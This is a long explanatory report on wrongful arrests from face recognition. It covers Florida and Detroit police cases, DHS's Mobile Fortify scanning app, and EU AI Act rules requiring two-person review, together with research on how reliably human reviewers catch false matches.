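The total is now at least 16. Police from Florence, Kentucky, had Alan Osorio arrested in Nebraska in January 2025 over a forged cheque. The ACLU's list of states where police had made such arrests did not include Kentucky, so his case was not already counted. The true number may be higher, because a case becomes known only if somebody discovers that police used face recognition and makes it public. Kimberlee Williams's arrest did not become public for almost five years. Some innocent people may also have pleaded guilty to get out of jail.

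### Whether the officers or the software erred

Face recognition can give police a lead when they have no other. After a gunman killed five people at a newspaper office in Annapolis, Maryland, in 2018, police used it to identify a suspect who would not give his name. New York's police reported 2,510 possible matches from 9,850 requests in 2019, including some in 68 murder cases. These figures do not show how many of the matches were correct or helped solve a crime. Still, a ban on face recognition would leave some serious crimes unsolved.

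Dillon does not ask for a ban on the technology. In *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*, he told Action News Jax that it was a tool but "doesn't replace police work".

The agencies involved in Dillon's arrest have each put the responsibility on someone else. Jacksonville Beach police said that whether to proceed with a warrant was "solely" the State Attorney's decision. This does not help Dillon much, because American prosecutors and judges are generally immune from damages claims over such decisions. A sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office had reported the face recognition hit on Dillon as a 93% match, but the sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that he would "probably kick you out of my office" for offering such a hit as probable cause.

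The Pinellas sheriff's office told Hipos and Yu (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest*, 2026) that facial recognition results are "never 'matches'" and that only the officer who treats them as probable cause is liable. It has called the mistake "a people problem". Biometric Update largely agrees in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, though it blames the police in particular.

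This argument is entirely right about another Jacksonville case. A sex offender using a dating app sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. The sheriff's office searched for the face in FACES and arrested the man in the pictures, a supermarket assistant manager. The software had correctly recognised him, so a perfect algorithm would have led to the same arrest. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) puts the cost to him at $45,000. A court also separated him from his children.

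The argument is weaker in Dillon's case. The software listed similar faces, as it was supposed to, but Dillon, who was innocent, became a suspect only because his face was on the list. Better software, or a rule against searching such poor images, might have kept him off it. The officers' mistake was also easy to foresee, because a score shown as a percentage looks like a probability.

The sheriff's office made much the same mistake again. In March 2026, long after prosecutors had dropped the charges against Dillon, police arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, over a stolen car in Jacksonville. According to the ACLU, the sheriff's staff had called the face recognition result an "85% match" and then shown the victim a line-up. Richardson had been at work 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. Because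 the office repeated the error, its training and the way it reports results are probably part of the cause.

The Jacksonville Beach policy already required officers to make their own identification and not rely solely on the software. But it did not specify what evidence would be enough, so O'Connell could have thought a line-up met the requirement. Daytona Beach, another Florida city, approved an agreement in August 2026 that also describes results as leads. The agreement adds quarterly reviews to count cases of misuse, according to Biometric Update's *Daytona Beach approves police facial recognition searches of driver's license photos*. These reviews could reveal a pattern of errors, but only after police had acted on the errors.

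A federal judge has now held an individual officer to such a policy, ruling in Osorio's case that a face recognition result alone did not give the Kentucky detective probable cause. The judge also refused him the immunity that often protects officers from lawsuits, according to HeadTopics' *ケンタッキー州のAI顔認識逮捕が憲法違反と判定 連邦裁判官の歴史的判決*. The judge saw no resemblance between Osorio and the man in the bank's footage, except that both were Black men with beards. The ruling may not settle cases like Dillon's, in which police can also point to a witness.

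### The Detroit settlement

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and accepted rules that address the witness problem. Police there may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition result, or only on a result followed by a line-up. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The settlement also required training on the technology's errors and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain a warrant.

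Under these rules, O'Connell could not have shown the manager Dillon's photograph, because he had no other evidence against Dillon. The rules leave room for argument about what counts as reliable evidence. An officer might claim that living near the crime scene was enough. That standard would still have protected Dillon, who did not live nearby, but not an innocent lookalike in Jacksonville Beach.

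There is little public evidence of the settlement's effect. The ACLU names three people whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a face search, in 2019, 2020 and February 2023, and none since the settlement. This is encouraging, but cases can take years to emerge, and Detroit had already tightened its policy in 2023. A better test would compare how many warrant applications before and after the change contained evidence that did not depend on the suspect's face.

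## Mobile Fortify: face scans by US immigration agents

Florida police took eight months to act on a face match and arrest Robert Dillon. US immigration agents run the same kind of search on a phone during a stop and can act on the result immediately.

Mobile Fortify is a face-scanning app that belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, uses it, as does Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, a public list of the department's AI systems, lists ICE's version as in operation since 20 May 2025. The public learned of the app on 26 June, when 404 Media reported on a leaked email telling ICE officers to use it on people whose identity they did not know.

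### From a photograph to an immigration status

The agent photographs someone's face with a phone, and the app sends the picture to CBP, which runs matching software supplied by NEC. ICE did not train or test this software, and its agents see only the results.

According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a February 2025 DHS privacy analysis, CBP first looks for the face in its Traveler Verification Service, which it built to check passengers at airports and borders. If there is no match, the agent can capture the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera and search IDENT, the government's largest biometric database. The agent can also photograph an identity document, and software will read the text on it. The app then displays "possible matches" with biographical details, often including immigration status.

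The State of Illinois and City of Chicago's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 12 January 2026, says DHS had used the app more than 100,000 times, or over 400 times a day. These figures don't include the number of matches, wrong matches or people arrested. The complaint also says one of the databases the app searches is a Border Patrol record of arrests and seizures. The databases together hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

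Nobody can decline a scan by Mobile Fortify, and DHS keeps every photograph and fingerprint taken with the app for 15 years, including those of US citizens and of people who match nobody. In CBP's programme at the border, citizens could decline to be photographed, and if they agreed, CBP deleted the picture as soon as it had verified their identity.

### Two wrong names for one woman

During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, agents scanned a detained woman's face twice with Mobile Fortify, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The account comes from a CBP official's testimony, which 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* made public. The AI Incident Database (2026), a catalogue of harm involving AI, dates the scans to October.

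According to the technology magazine WIRED, the agent's stated grounds for holding her were that she spoke Spanish, she was with other people who seemed to be noncitizens, and the app had returned a possible match. He also testified that the app did not show how strong the match was, so he had compared the faces by eye.

These are poor grounds. More than 40 million people in the United States speak Spanish at home, and most of them are citizens. The match cannot explain why agents first detained her, because she was already in custody when they scanned her. It might have been a reason to keep holding her, but the second scan contradicted the first, which should have made the agent doubt both.

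Federal law allows immigration officers to arrest someone without a warrant only if they have reason to believe the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. Courts read "reason to believe" as probable cause. DHS has said publicly that it makes arrests on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard, and that the Supreme Court has approved this. The order DHS seems to have had in mind concerned brief stops. In late 2025, federal judges in Washington, D.C., and Colorado found that agents had been making arrests without meeting the legal requirements.

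### Why a possible match cannot verify identity

Mobile Fortify's face search is identification, so it starts from the face alone and does not test a claim about who the person is. A possible match means that someone in the database looks like the person scanned. Several other people may look like her too, or she may not be in the database at all.

The size of the database makes this worse. Suppose that two strangers' photographs have a one in a billion chance of matching, a thousand times lower than in NIST's border test. By the formula given earlier, a search of 1.2 billion images of other people would still have about a 70% chance of producing at least one false match. The chance would be lower if the app searches only part of the collection, or if many of the images show the same people. For 250 million images, it would be about 22%. CBP could reduce it further by raising the threshold,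 but the app would then miss more true matches.

The search can clear a citizen whose passport photograph is in the Traveler Verification Service. A citizen who has never had a passport or dealt with DHS may have no photograph there. If she has none, any match is false, and the best possible result is no match, which is not evidence that she is foreign.

Agents could instead do a true verification by asking for a name and date of birth, retrieving the passport or visa photograph held under that name, and comparing it with the person's face. This requires one comparison instead of hundreds of millions, and the app already reads text from identity documents. It would at least test what the person had said, though it would not help someone with no photograph on file.

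Even when the app identifies a person correctly, it may show the wrong immigration status. If a woman's visa photograph dates from 2010 and she became a citizen in 2020, the app may show her old record. An agent who trusts the face match has no reason to suspect that the record is out of date.

### Whether the app outranks a birth certificate

In the autumn of 2025, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials had called an apparent match by the app a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate" if the app identifies the person as an alien. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, and many others repeated his statement.

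Thompson was describing what officials had told him and did not quote a written rule. He said that an officer may ignore a birth certificate, which leaves the choice to the officer. 404 Media later made the claim stronger, writing in an article on the Oregon case that ICE had told lawmakers the app should be trusted over a birth certificate, which sounds like an instruction.

When 404 Media asked about the technology in October 2025, DHS would neither confirm nor deny its methods. It has since contradicted what Thompson heard. *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*, in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, reported in June 2026 that the department calls the app's results advisory and says they are neither the sole nor the main basis for enforcement. Agents must confirm a result by other means. *El ICE y las nuevas formas de rastrear migrantes*, also in La Nación, adds that officers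 may accept, reject or question the app's results.

404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* quotes a passage from the February 2025 privacy analysis saying that ICE will take no action on people who do not match its "hotlist", unless circumstances point to other violations of law. This does not protect people whom the app matches wrongly. A 2015 ICE directive told officers to have the agency's lawyers assess claims to citizenship and not to detain anyone who had good evidence of it. A birth certificate would normally be such evidence.

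Thompson opposes the app, but he named his source and gave a specific example, so his account deserves some weight. His account shows what ICE officials were telling Congress in 2025, which may not be what every agent learned or what ICE tells agents now. The department's written position also permits more than it seems to. In Oregon, the match was one of three grounds for holding the woman, so the agent could say it was not the sole basis.

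### Contesting a result

A person cannot refuse the scan, but can say that the result is wrong, show documents and ask for a supervisor. American citizens do not have to carry proof of citizenship, so many will have nothing to show. Someone the app has mistaken for another person could also ask for a fingerprint check. Under the procedure in the privacy analysis, the app offers this check when the face search finds nothing, so a false match may end the search before an agent takes fingerprints, which are the better test. An agent who has doubts should take them anyway, but the published procedure gives the person no right to insist.

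If the agents arrest someone, federal regulations require a second officer to examine the case unless none is readily available. The person is already in custody by then, and the review will be of little use if the second officer only reads the same screen. Staff also normally take full fingerprints at an ICE office, which may reveal a false face match.

The DHS inventory lists both the app's appeal process and its pre-deployment testing as "in-progress", although the testing should have finished before agents began using the app. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the department had not yet developed a suitable fail-safe to limit the risk of serious harm. An April 2025 White House memo gave agencies a year to put safeguards, including appeals, in place for "high-impact" AI such as this app.

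The ordinary courts are therefore the main remedy. A detained person can ask a federal judge to order their release. In an immigration court, the government must first prove that the person is foreign, and a lawyer could argue that a match is not enough because the department describes the results as advisory. Both routes take time, and the person may spend that time in detention. The government does not provide a free lawyer for most people in immigration court.

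People wrongly detained by immigration agents have a harder time getting compensation than those wrongly arrested by local police. Dillon and others could sue under Section 1983, but that law does not cover federal agents acting under federal law. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), a case about a Border Patrol agent, the US Supreme Court made it almost impossible to sue individual agents for violating the Constitution. A victim can still sue the United States for false imprisonment, but must first file a claim with the agency, which has six months to respond.

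### Citizens whom agents stopped

The Illinois complaint describes several alleged stops of US citizens in and around Chicago in the autumn of 2025. The app's reported role varied from stop to stop.

| Person | What agents allegedly did | Part played by the app |
|---|---|---|
| Jesus Gutierrez, walking home from the gym in Chicago | Handcuffed him in an SUV without number plates after he said he was a citizen but had no identification | Agents scanned him, then accepted that he was a citizen |
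| A 16-year-old cycling near a high school in Aurora, 10 October | Stopped him and asked about his citizenship | An agent asked, "Can you do facial?" and another appeared to photograph him; result not given |
| A man on his way to work, about 27 October | Pulled him over, photographed him and told him to take off his hat so they could "run" his information | Probably scanned; result not given |
| A landscaper in Evanston, 21 October | Handcuffed him until he proved his citizenship | None mentioned |
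| Residents of a block of flats in the South Shore district, 30 September | Tied their hands and held them outside for a long time during a raid | None mentioned |

None of these accounts shows the app misidentifying a citizen as an alien. The Oregon scans are the one clear case of error, but 404 Media's report does not describe the woman as a citizen. The accounts are too few to suggest that the app never makes this mistake, and an agent's error might become public only if the person affected found a lawyer.

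Gutierrez's case gives some support to the government's defence of the app. Officials say it speeds up arrests and has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. An agent who can confirm in a minute that a man is a citizen does not have to drive him to an office to check. Some of the people in the table might have been released sooner if agents had scanned their faces.

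But the agents put Gutierrez in handcuffs before they scanned him. The app ended his detention, but it may also have made the agents more willing to detain him, since they knew they could check his identity afterwards. For the public to know which effect is larger, DHS would have to publish how often agents detained people before scanning them, how long they held them and how many turned out to be citizens.

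### The rules DHS removed

In September 2023 DHS issued Directive 026-11, which it described as the most extensive set of requirements for face recognition at any federal agency. The directive required tests for bias and a review of every use by the department's privacy and civil rights offices. It also barred the use of face recognition as the sole basis for any law enforcement or civil enforcement action. According to the complaint, DHS rescinded the directive on or before 14 February 2025, about three months before Mobile Fortify went into operation.

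The directive would not have let Gutierrez refuse a scan, because citizens could opt out only outside law enforcement. Its ban on acting on a match alone would not clearly have helped the woman in Oregon, since the agent gave two other grounds. The testing and review requirements would probably have made more difference, because the department would have had to examine the app before agents used it in the street. Staff outside ICE might then have asked why the app did not show how strong a match was.

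Thompson has proposed a law, the *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, that would confine the app to ports of entry. According to a summary by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, DHS would also have to destroy any new picture or fingerprint of a citizen within 12 hours. This would address the 15-year storage, but DHS would first have to establish who was a citizen.

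### Scans by local police

The department has instead been moving to give the technology to more officers. Under 287(g) agreements, named after the section of immigration law that authorises them, local police can do some immigration work under ICE's supervision. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that more than a thousand agencies might receive a face recognition app. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access.

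According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, the local version would search more than 250 million visa and DHS records. The officer would then receive a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for getting more information from the agency.

A code is even harder to dispute than a name. If the app shows a federal agent another woman's name and photograph, the woman he has scanned can point to the differences and produce a driving licence. A local officer who sees only a code has nothing to compare with her papers until someone at ICE supplies the details by phone, and she would be detained during the wait.

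### The lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago

Illinois and Chicago sued over Operation Midway Blitz, the immigration campaign that began in the Chicago area in September 2025, and face scanning was one of several practices they challenged. They argued that Congress had allowed DHS to collect biometric data only from certain groups, such as visa applicants, travellers at the border and immigrants already in removal proceedings. Gutierrez was not in any of these groups. They also said that the scans overrode the Illinois constitution, which protects privacy more strongly than the federal one.

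Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on 30 November 2026 without deciding whether the scans were lawful. She found that the state and city had sued after many of the agents had left, which made any future misconduct speculative (Miller, 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*). She wrote that she "does not condone" the administration's actions. A judge in Minnesota had already dismissed a suit over a similar operation after the government argued that the operation was over (CBS News, *Lawsuit alleging ICE agents violated protesters' constitutional rights*). That suit concerned the treatment of protesters, not the app.

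These rulings make it hard to challenge a practice that moves from city to city. The Chicago campaign had run for four months when the plaintiffs filed, and the court took more than ten months to rule. A resident whose photograph DHS is keeping until 2040 might have a better claim than the state, because DHS still holds the photograph after the agents leave. That person could ask a court to order DHS to delete it, though this would not stop agents from scanning other people.

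Ellis told Illinois and Chicago to focus on policies that affect them directly and that agents are actively enforcing when the state and city file. They have until 1 February 2027 to try again.

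## Europe's two-person rule and whether human reviewers catch machine errors

The immigration agent in Oregon who used Mobile Fortify checked its match alone, by eye. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will require at least two people to check some face matches. It covers "remote biometric identification", which includes most face recognition by surveillance camera. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the user of such a system may not act or decide anything based on an identification until two or more people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

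"Action" includes a guard walking over to a customer because of an alert, so both checks have to come first, and by then the customer may have left. A shop with one guard on duty could hardly use the system unless it sent the pictures to reviewers elsewhere.

The rest of Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the operator must choose suitable people as reviewers and give them "the necessary support".

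### Which machines the rule covers

The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. A badge gate falls outside this definition because the worker presents herself to it and it searches no database. The Act's list of high-risk systems, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, expressly excludes this kind of verification.

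Some one-to-many searches also fall outside the rule. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a set of worked examples, excludes a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned fans, because visitors must step in front of it to get in. It also excludes a corridor that recognises registered visitors as they walk through, even if guards or automatic doors eject everyone else. But a ceiling camera in the stadium is covered if the operator uses it to identify offenders after a fight.

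This distinction makes sense as a protection against secret surveillance, since a fan at the entrance knows about the check and can complain on the spot, but it makes less sense as a protection against error. The entrance camera searches a list, so like the ceiling camera it can mistake an innocent fan for a banned one, but only the ceiling camera's match needs two people to confirm it.

A shop camera that scans everyone who walks in is probably more like the ceiling camera, because customers don't step up to it to ask for entry. The rule would not cover the school gun detector, because it looks for objects, or Israel's contact tracing, because it identified phones. The Act does not apply to British police and shops when they use face recognition in Britain.

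### The exception for police and border officials

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption requires a law, but a government that wants its police to act on one officer's check can pass one. There is a reasonable case for doing so when a camera picks out a terrorism suspect at night and only one trained reviewer is on duty. But a false match is most likely to lead to detention when police or border officials act on it, and these are the uses the exemption covers.

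Police who use live face recognition in public places are still subject to a weaker rule, in the third paragraph of *Article 5*, which forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is based solely on the system's output. The Act bans police from using the technology this way except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, preventing a terrorist attack and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. For these purposes, *Article 5* requires prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, stresses that the ban covers only live remote identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. It therefore doesn't affect a shop's own camera.

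Article 26(10) applies the same ban to searches of recorded images. Police must also get authorisation for a targeted search for a suspect, within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they base the search on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

The search that led police to Robert Dillon was an initial identification, so a European detective could have run it without asking a judge. Article 26(10) would have barred the detective from arresting Dillon on the match alone, but the detective could argue that a witness's choice in a line-up meant the decision no longer rested "solely" on the software. Detroit's rules close that gap.

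### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay was meant to give businesses more time because many of the technical standards were unfinished. The table combines the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with those of two older data protection laws.

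| Provision | Who must follow it | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(3) | Police using live face recognition in public | Prior authorisation; no adverse legal decision based solely on the output | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Users of remote biometric identification, subject to the police and border exception | Two people confirm each identification | 2 December 2027 |
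| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Police searching recorded images | No adverse legal decision based solely on the output | 2 December 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Companies and most public bodies | Limits on solely automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Police and prosecutors, through national law | Limits on solely automated decisions | May 2018 |

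Some systems have longer to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists deadlines of August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities already use, and the end of 2030 for AI components of the EU's large shared databases, including those for visas and border crossings. So in December 2026, nobody in Europe has a right under the Act to have two people check a face match.

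### When a signature does not count

Until then, people have to rely mainly on the two older laws. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the decision uses biometric data to identify someone, the operator also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

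The GDPR does not cover police work against crime. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires each country to ban solely automated decisions in this work too, if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions. That law must provide safeguards, but the article names only one, the right to human intervention.

Suppose a gate in a French office block locks because its software has matched a visitor to a thief. If no employee was involved, Article 22 plainly applies. The operator might try to avoid it by having a guard press "confirm" before the gate locks. Whether Article 22 still applies then depends on what "solely" means.

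The Court of Justice of the European Union came close to answering this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor report on her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score, it described the method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the court reasoned, SCHUFA could escape Article 22 by calling its score a preparatory step. The woman would then have been unable to get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made a decision, or from the bank, which did not know how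 the score worked.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement made no difference because bank staff were following the scores. This goes slightly beyond the judgment, since the court did not examine how any bank employee handled an application. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result rested on a finding of fact about how often low scores led to refusal. Another court could reach a different result for a lender whose staff often departed from the score.

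By the same reasoning, a face match is itself a decision if guards eject nearly everyone the software flags. Guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 support this. They require human review to be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Reviewers who usually agree with the machine may still be checking its alerts carefully. If 199 of every 200 alerts are right, as the Metropolitan Police's figures suggest, an excellent reviewer and one who never looked would both confirm almost all of them. An operator can tell the two apart by adding known false matches to the queue and counting how many the reviewer passes. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of bags that don't contain them.

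The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a wider revision of digital law. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that a company could justify an automated decision as necessary simply because it designed its service that way. EDRi welcomed a draft from the member states that appeared to drop the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament must wait until its members agree theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

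### How well people check a match

All these rules assume that a person who reviews a false match will often notice the error. The best recent test of this is *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). The researchers showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of faces, half of which were of the same person. Each pair stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They had been told, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

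Seeing the system's answer raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better still by copying it every time. They overruled some of its correct answers and often accepted its wrong ones.

On the six pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer made people less accurate. Compared with their unaided answers, the share of correct answers fell by 31% with the longest viewing time and by about 45% with the two shorter ones. Participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer in 30% of cases when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been sure switched in 6.7% of cases, whether the system was right or wrong. Switching evidently depended much more on how doubtful people felt than on whether the system was right.

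Six pairs is a small sample, and only three of them were false matches, the kind of error that gets an innocent person stopped. The researchers also chose pairs that were hardest for the real algorithm behind the simulation. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, showed the same pattern but no statistically significant effects. Participants could no longer see the faces when the system's answer appeared, whereas a reviewer at a desk can look again.

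Other experiments have had similar results. In three experiments reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), people judged pairs of faces already labelled "same" or "different" on screen. They were less accurate when the label was wrong, even though, according to Hua and colleagues, they had been told to ignore the labels. The software seems to have more influence when images are harder to judge. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) reports an experiment in which 150 people reviewed the software's answers, some of them for faces with digitally added masks. A blurred or shadowed face from a security camera may well have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test that.

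The volunteers in these studies saw many false matches. Real reviewers may see only a few a year, which could make them worse at spotting them. Papesh and Goldinger found in *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected* (2014) that people missed a larger share of the mismatched pairs when only 10% of pairs were mismatched than when half were. Letting them take a second look did not solve the problem.

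### Training and talent

Article 14(5) requires reviewers to be trained, but this is less of a safeguard than it seems. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues gave people lists of similar faces that software had picked from a large collection of passport photographs, much like the lists detectives receive. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists of adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who compare faces in detail for a living, did 20 percentage points better.

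The examiners' advantage may come from long training, natural ability or both. Short courses don't appear to provide it. In *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?* (2019), Towler and colleagues found that professional courses lasting half a day or less had no lasting effect on accuracy, although 93% of trainees thought they had improved. Some evidence suggested that a three-day course helped. An operator could therefore gain more by testing applicants and hiring those who are good at comparing faces than by sending existing guards on a course, although certificates of attendance might still satisfy an inspector.

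### Two reviewers, or one reviewer twice

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that she catches errors the first one missed. Take 100 false matches, and suppose that each reviewer wrongly passes 30% of those she sees. The first reviewer passes 30. If the second judges independently, she passes 30% of these, and 9 false matches get through. If she always follows the first, all 30 get through, and the operator has paid two people to do the work of one. If she follows the first half the time and judges for herself the other half, the number is

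30 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5.

A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has confirmed a match is likely to lean towards confirming it too, on top of any influence from the software. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how alike pairs of faces were. Some saw an earlier decision, which they were told came from a computer or from another person, and it swayed them equally in both cases.

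Article 14(5) requires the two people to check "separately". A regulator could reasonably read that word as requiring the operator to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, though the article doesn't expressly require this. Hiding the answer takes almost no effort.

Even reviewers who never communicate can make the same mistake, because they are looking at the same two faces. Suppose that 25 of the 100 false matches involve near-doubles whom every reviewer would accept, and that each reviewer also accepts 5 of the other 75. Each reviewer then accepts 30 false matches, but both accept the same 25 near-doubles and, on average, about a third of one match from the rest. Adding the second reviewer reduces the errors from 30 to about 25, compared with 9 if the reviewers' errors were independent. A second reviewer would not help someone like Shaun Thompson, whom London police mistook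 for his brother.

The 30% in this example may be too low. According to the Metropolitan Police's figures for most of 2025, officers approached the person after 8 of 12 false alerts. If two independent reviewers each passed false matches at that rate, about 44% would get past both.

A second check also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer confirms 95% of true matches, two independent reviewers will both confirm only about 90%, so about one in ten correctly matched people is not stopped. That loss is minor in a shop, but it might not be during a search for a bomber at an airport, and a government could use the figure to defend an exemption from the rule.

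### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like Article 14(5) can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most relied on people to do things they are bad at, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. The promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system. When the system harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

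Florida's police agencies did much the same after Dillon's arrest, when they blamed the officers who had relied on the match. Green would require an agency, before it buys anything, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm as planned. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One answer to Green is that the Act also sets accuracy, risk management and record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 describes human oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain despite these requirements. Green's criticism is more serious for a law whose only safeguard is human review.

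In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that institutions should be designed to account for the unreliability of human overseers. He draws on democratic theory, which has long assumed that people in power may be incompetent or have bad incentives. His principles include making decisions collectively and holding overseers accountable for them. A two-person rule fits this approach if someone also oversees the two reviewers.

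Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a human may serve purposes besides correcting errors, such as treating someone with dignity, explaining what is happening or slowing the process down. Delay has some value in a street stop, because an officer who must wait for two confirmations can't rush at a stranger. But a wrongly detained person mainly wants to be released, so a reviewer who treats her politely but confirms the false match is of little use to her.

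The disagreement depends largely on what would happen without the rule. If a promise of oversight persuaded a city to buy face recognition it would otherwise not have used, Green is right to count every wrongful stop against that promise. If the city would have bought the cameras anyway, even reviewers who catch only a third of false matches spare some people a wrongful stop. Article 14(5) does not require operators to measure how many false matches their reviewers catch. Requiring them to publish the results of planted tests would answer much of Green's objection and show governments whether the rule is worth its cost.

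### A review that can free someone

The easiest improvement is to have each reviewer record an answer before seeing what the software or a colleague decided. The experiment by Hua and colleagues shows that this isn't enough if reviewers can then change their answers, so the first answers have to count. An operator could refuse to act whenever either reviewer's first answer was "different", or could combine the answers by a formula. Earlier research that Hua and colleagues cite found that combining independent human and software judgements can outperform either alone.

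Giving reviewers more time is less certain to help. Hua and colleagues found that people were more accurate on their own with 10 seconds than with 2, but their final accuracy hardly differed (79.8% against 77.6%). The system's errors reduced people's accuracy less when they had longer to look, but this difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers probably need time mainly to find information that the pictures don't show.

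Reviewers can't tell two people who look nearly identical apart by studying their faces for longer, but an address, a fingerprint or a work record might distinguish them. At least one of the two reviewers should therefore have the file behind the watchlist entry and be able to question the flagged person. Israel's quarantine appeal line failed in this respect because its operators could not check the location data that callers disputed.

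The reviewer also needs the power to have a detained person released. Article 14 provides for overriding the software's output, but an override doesn't help a person in handcuffs unless it reaches whoever is holding her. At Kenwood High School, reviewers correctly cancelled the gun alert within two minutes, but police still came.

The AI Act's right to an explanation comes too late to free someone a machine has stopped. *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (ai-act-law.eu) lets a person adversely affected by a decision ask what part a high-risk system played in it, but only after the decision is made. Someone stuck at a gate needs a button or phone number that reaches a reviewer within minutes. An operator could also let the person go if no reviewer responds within, say, five minutes, much as a fail-safe lock opens when the power fails.
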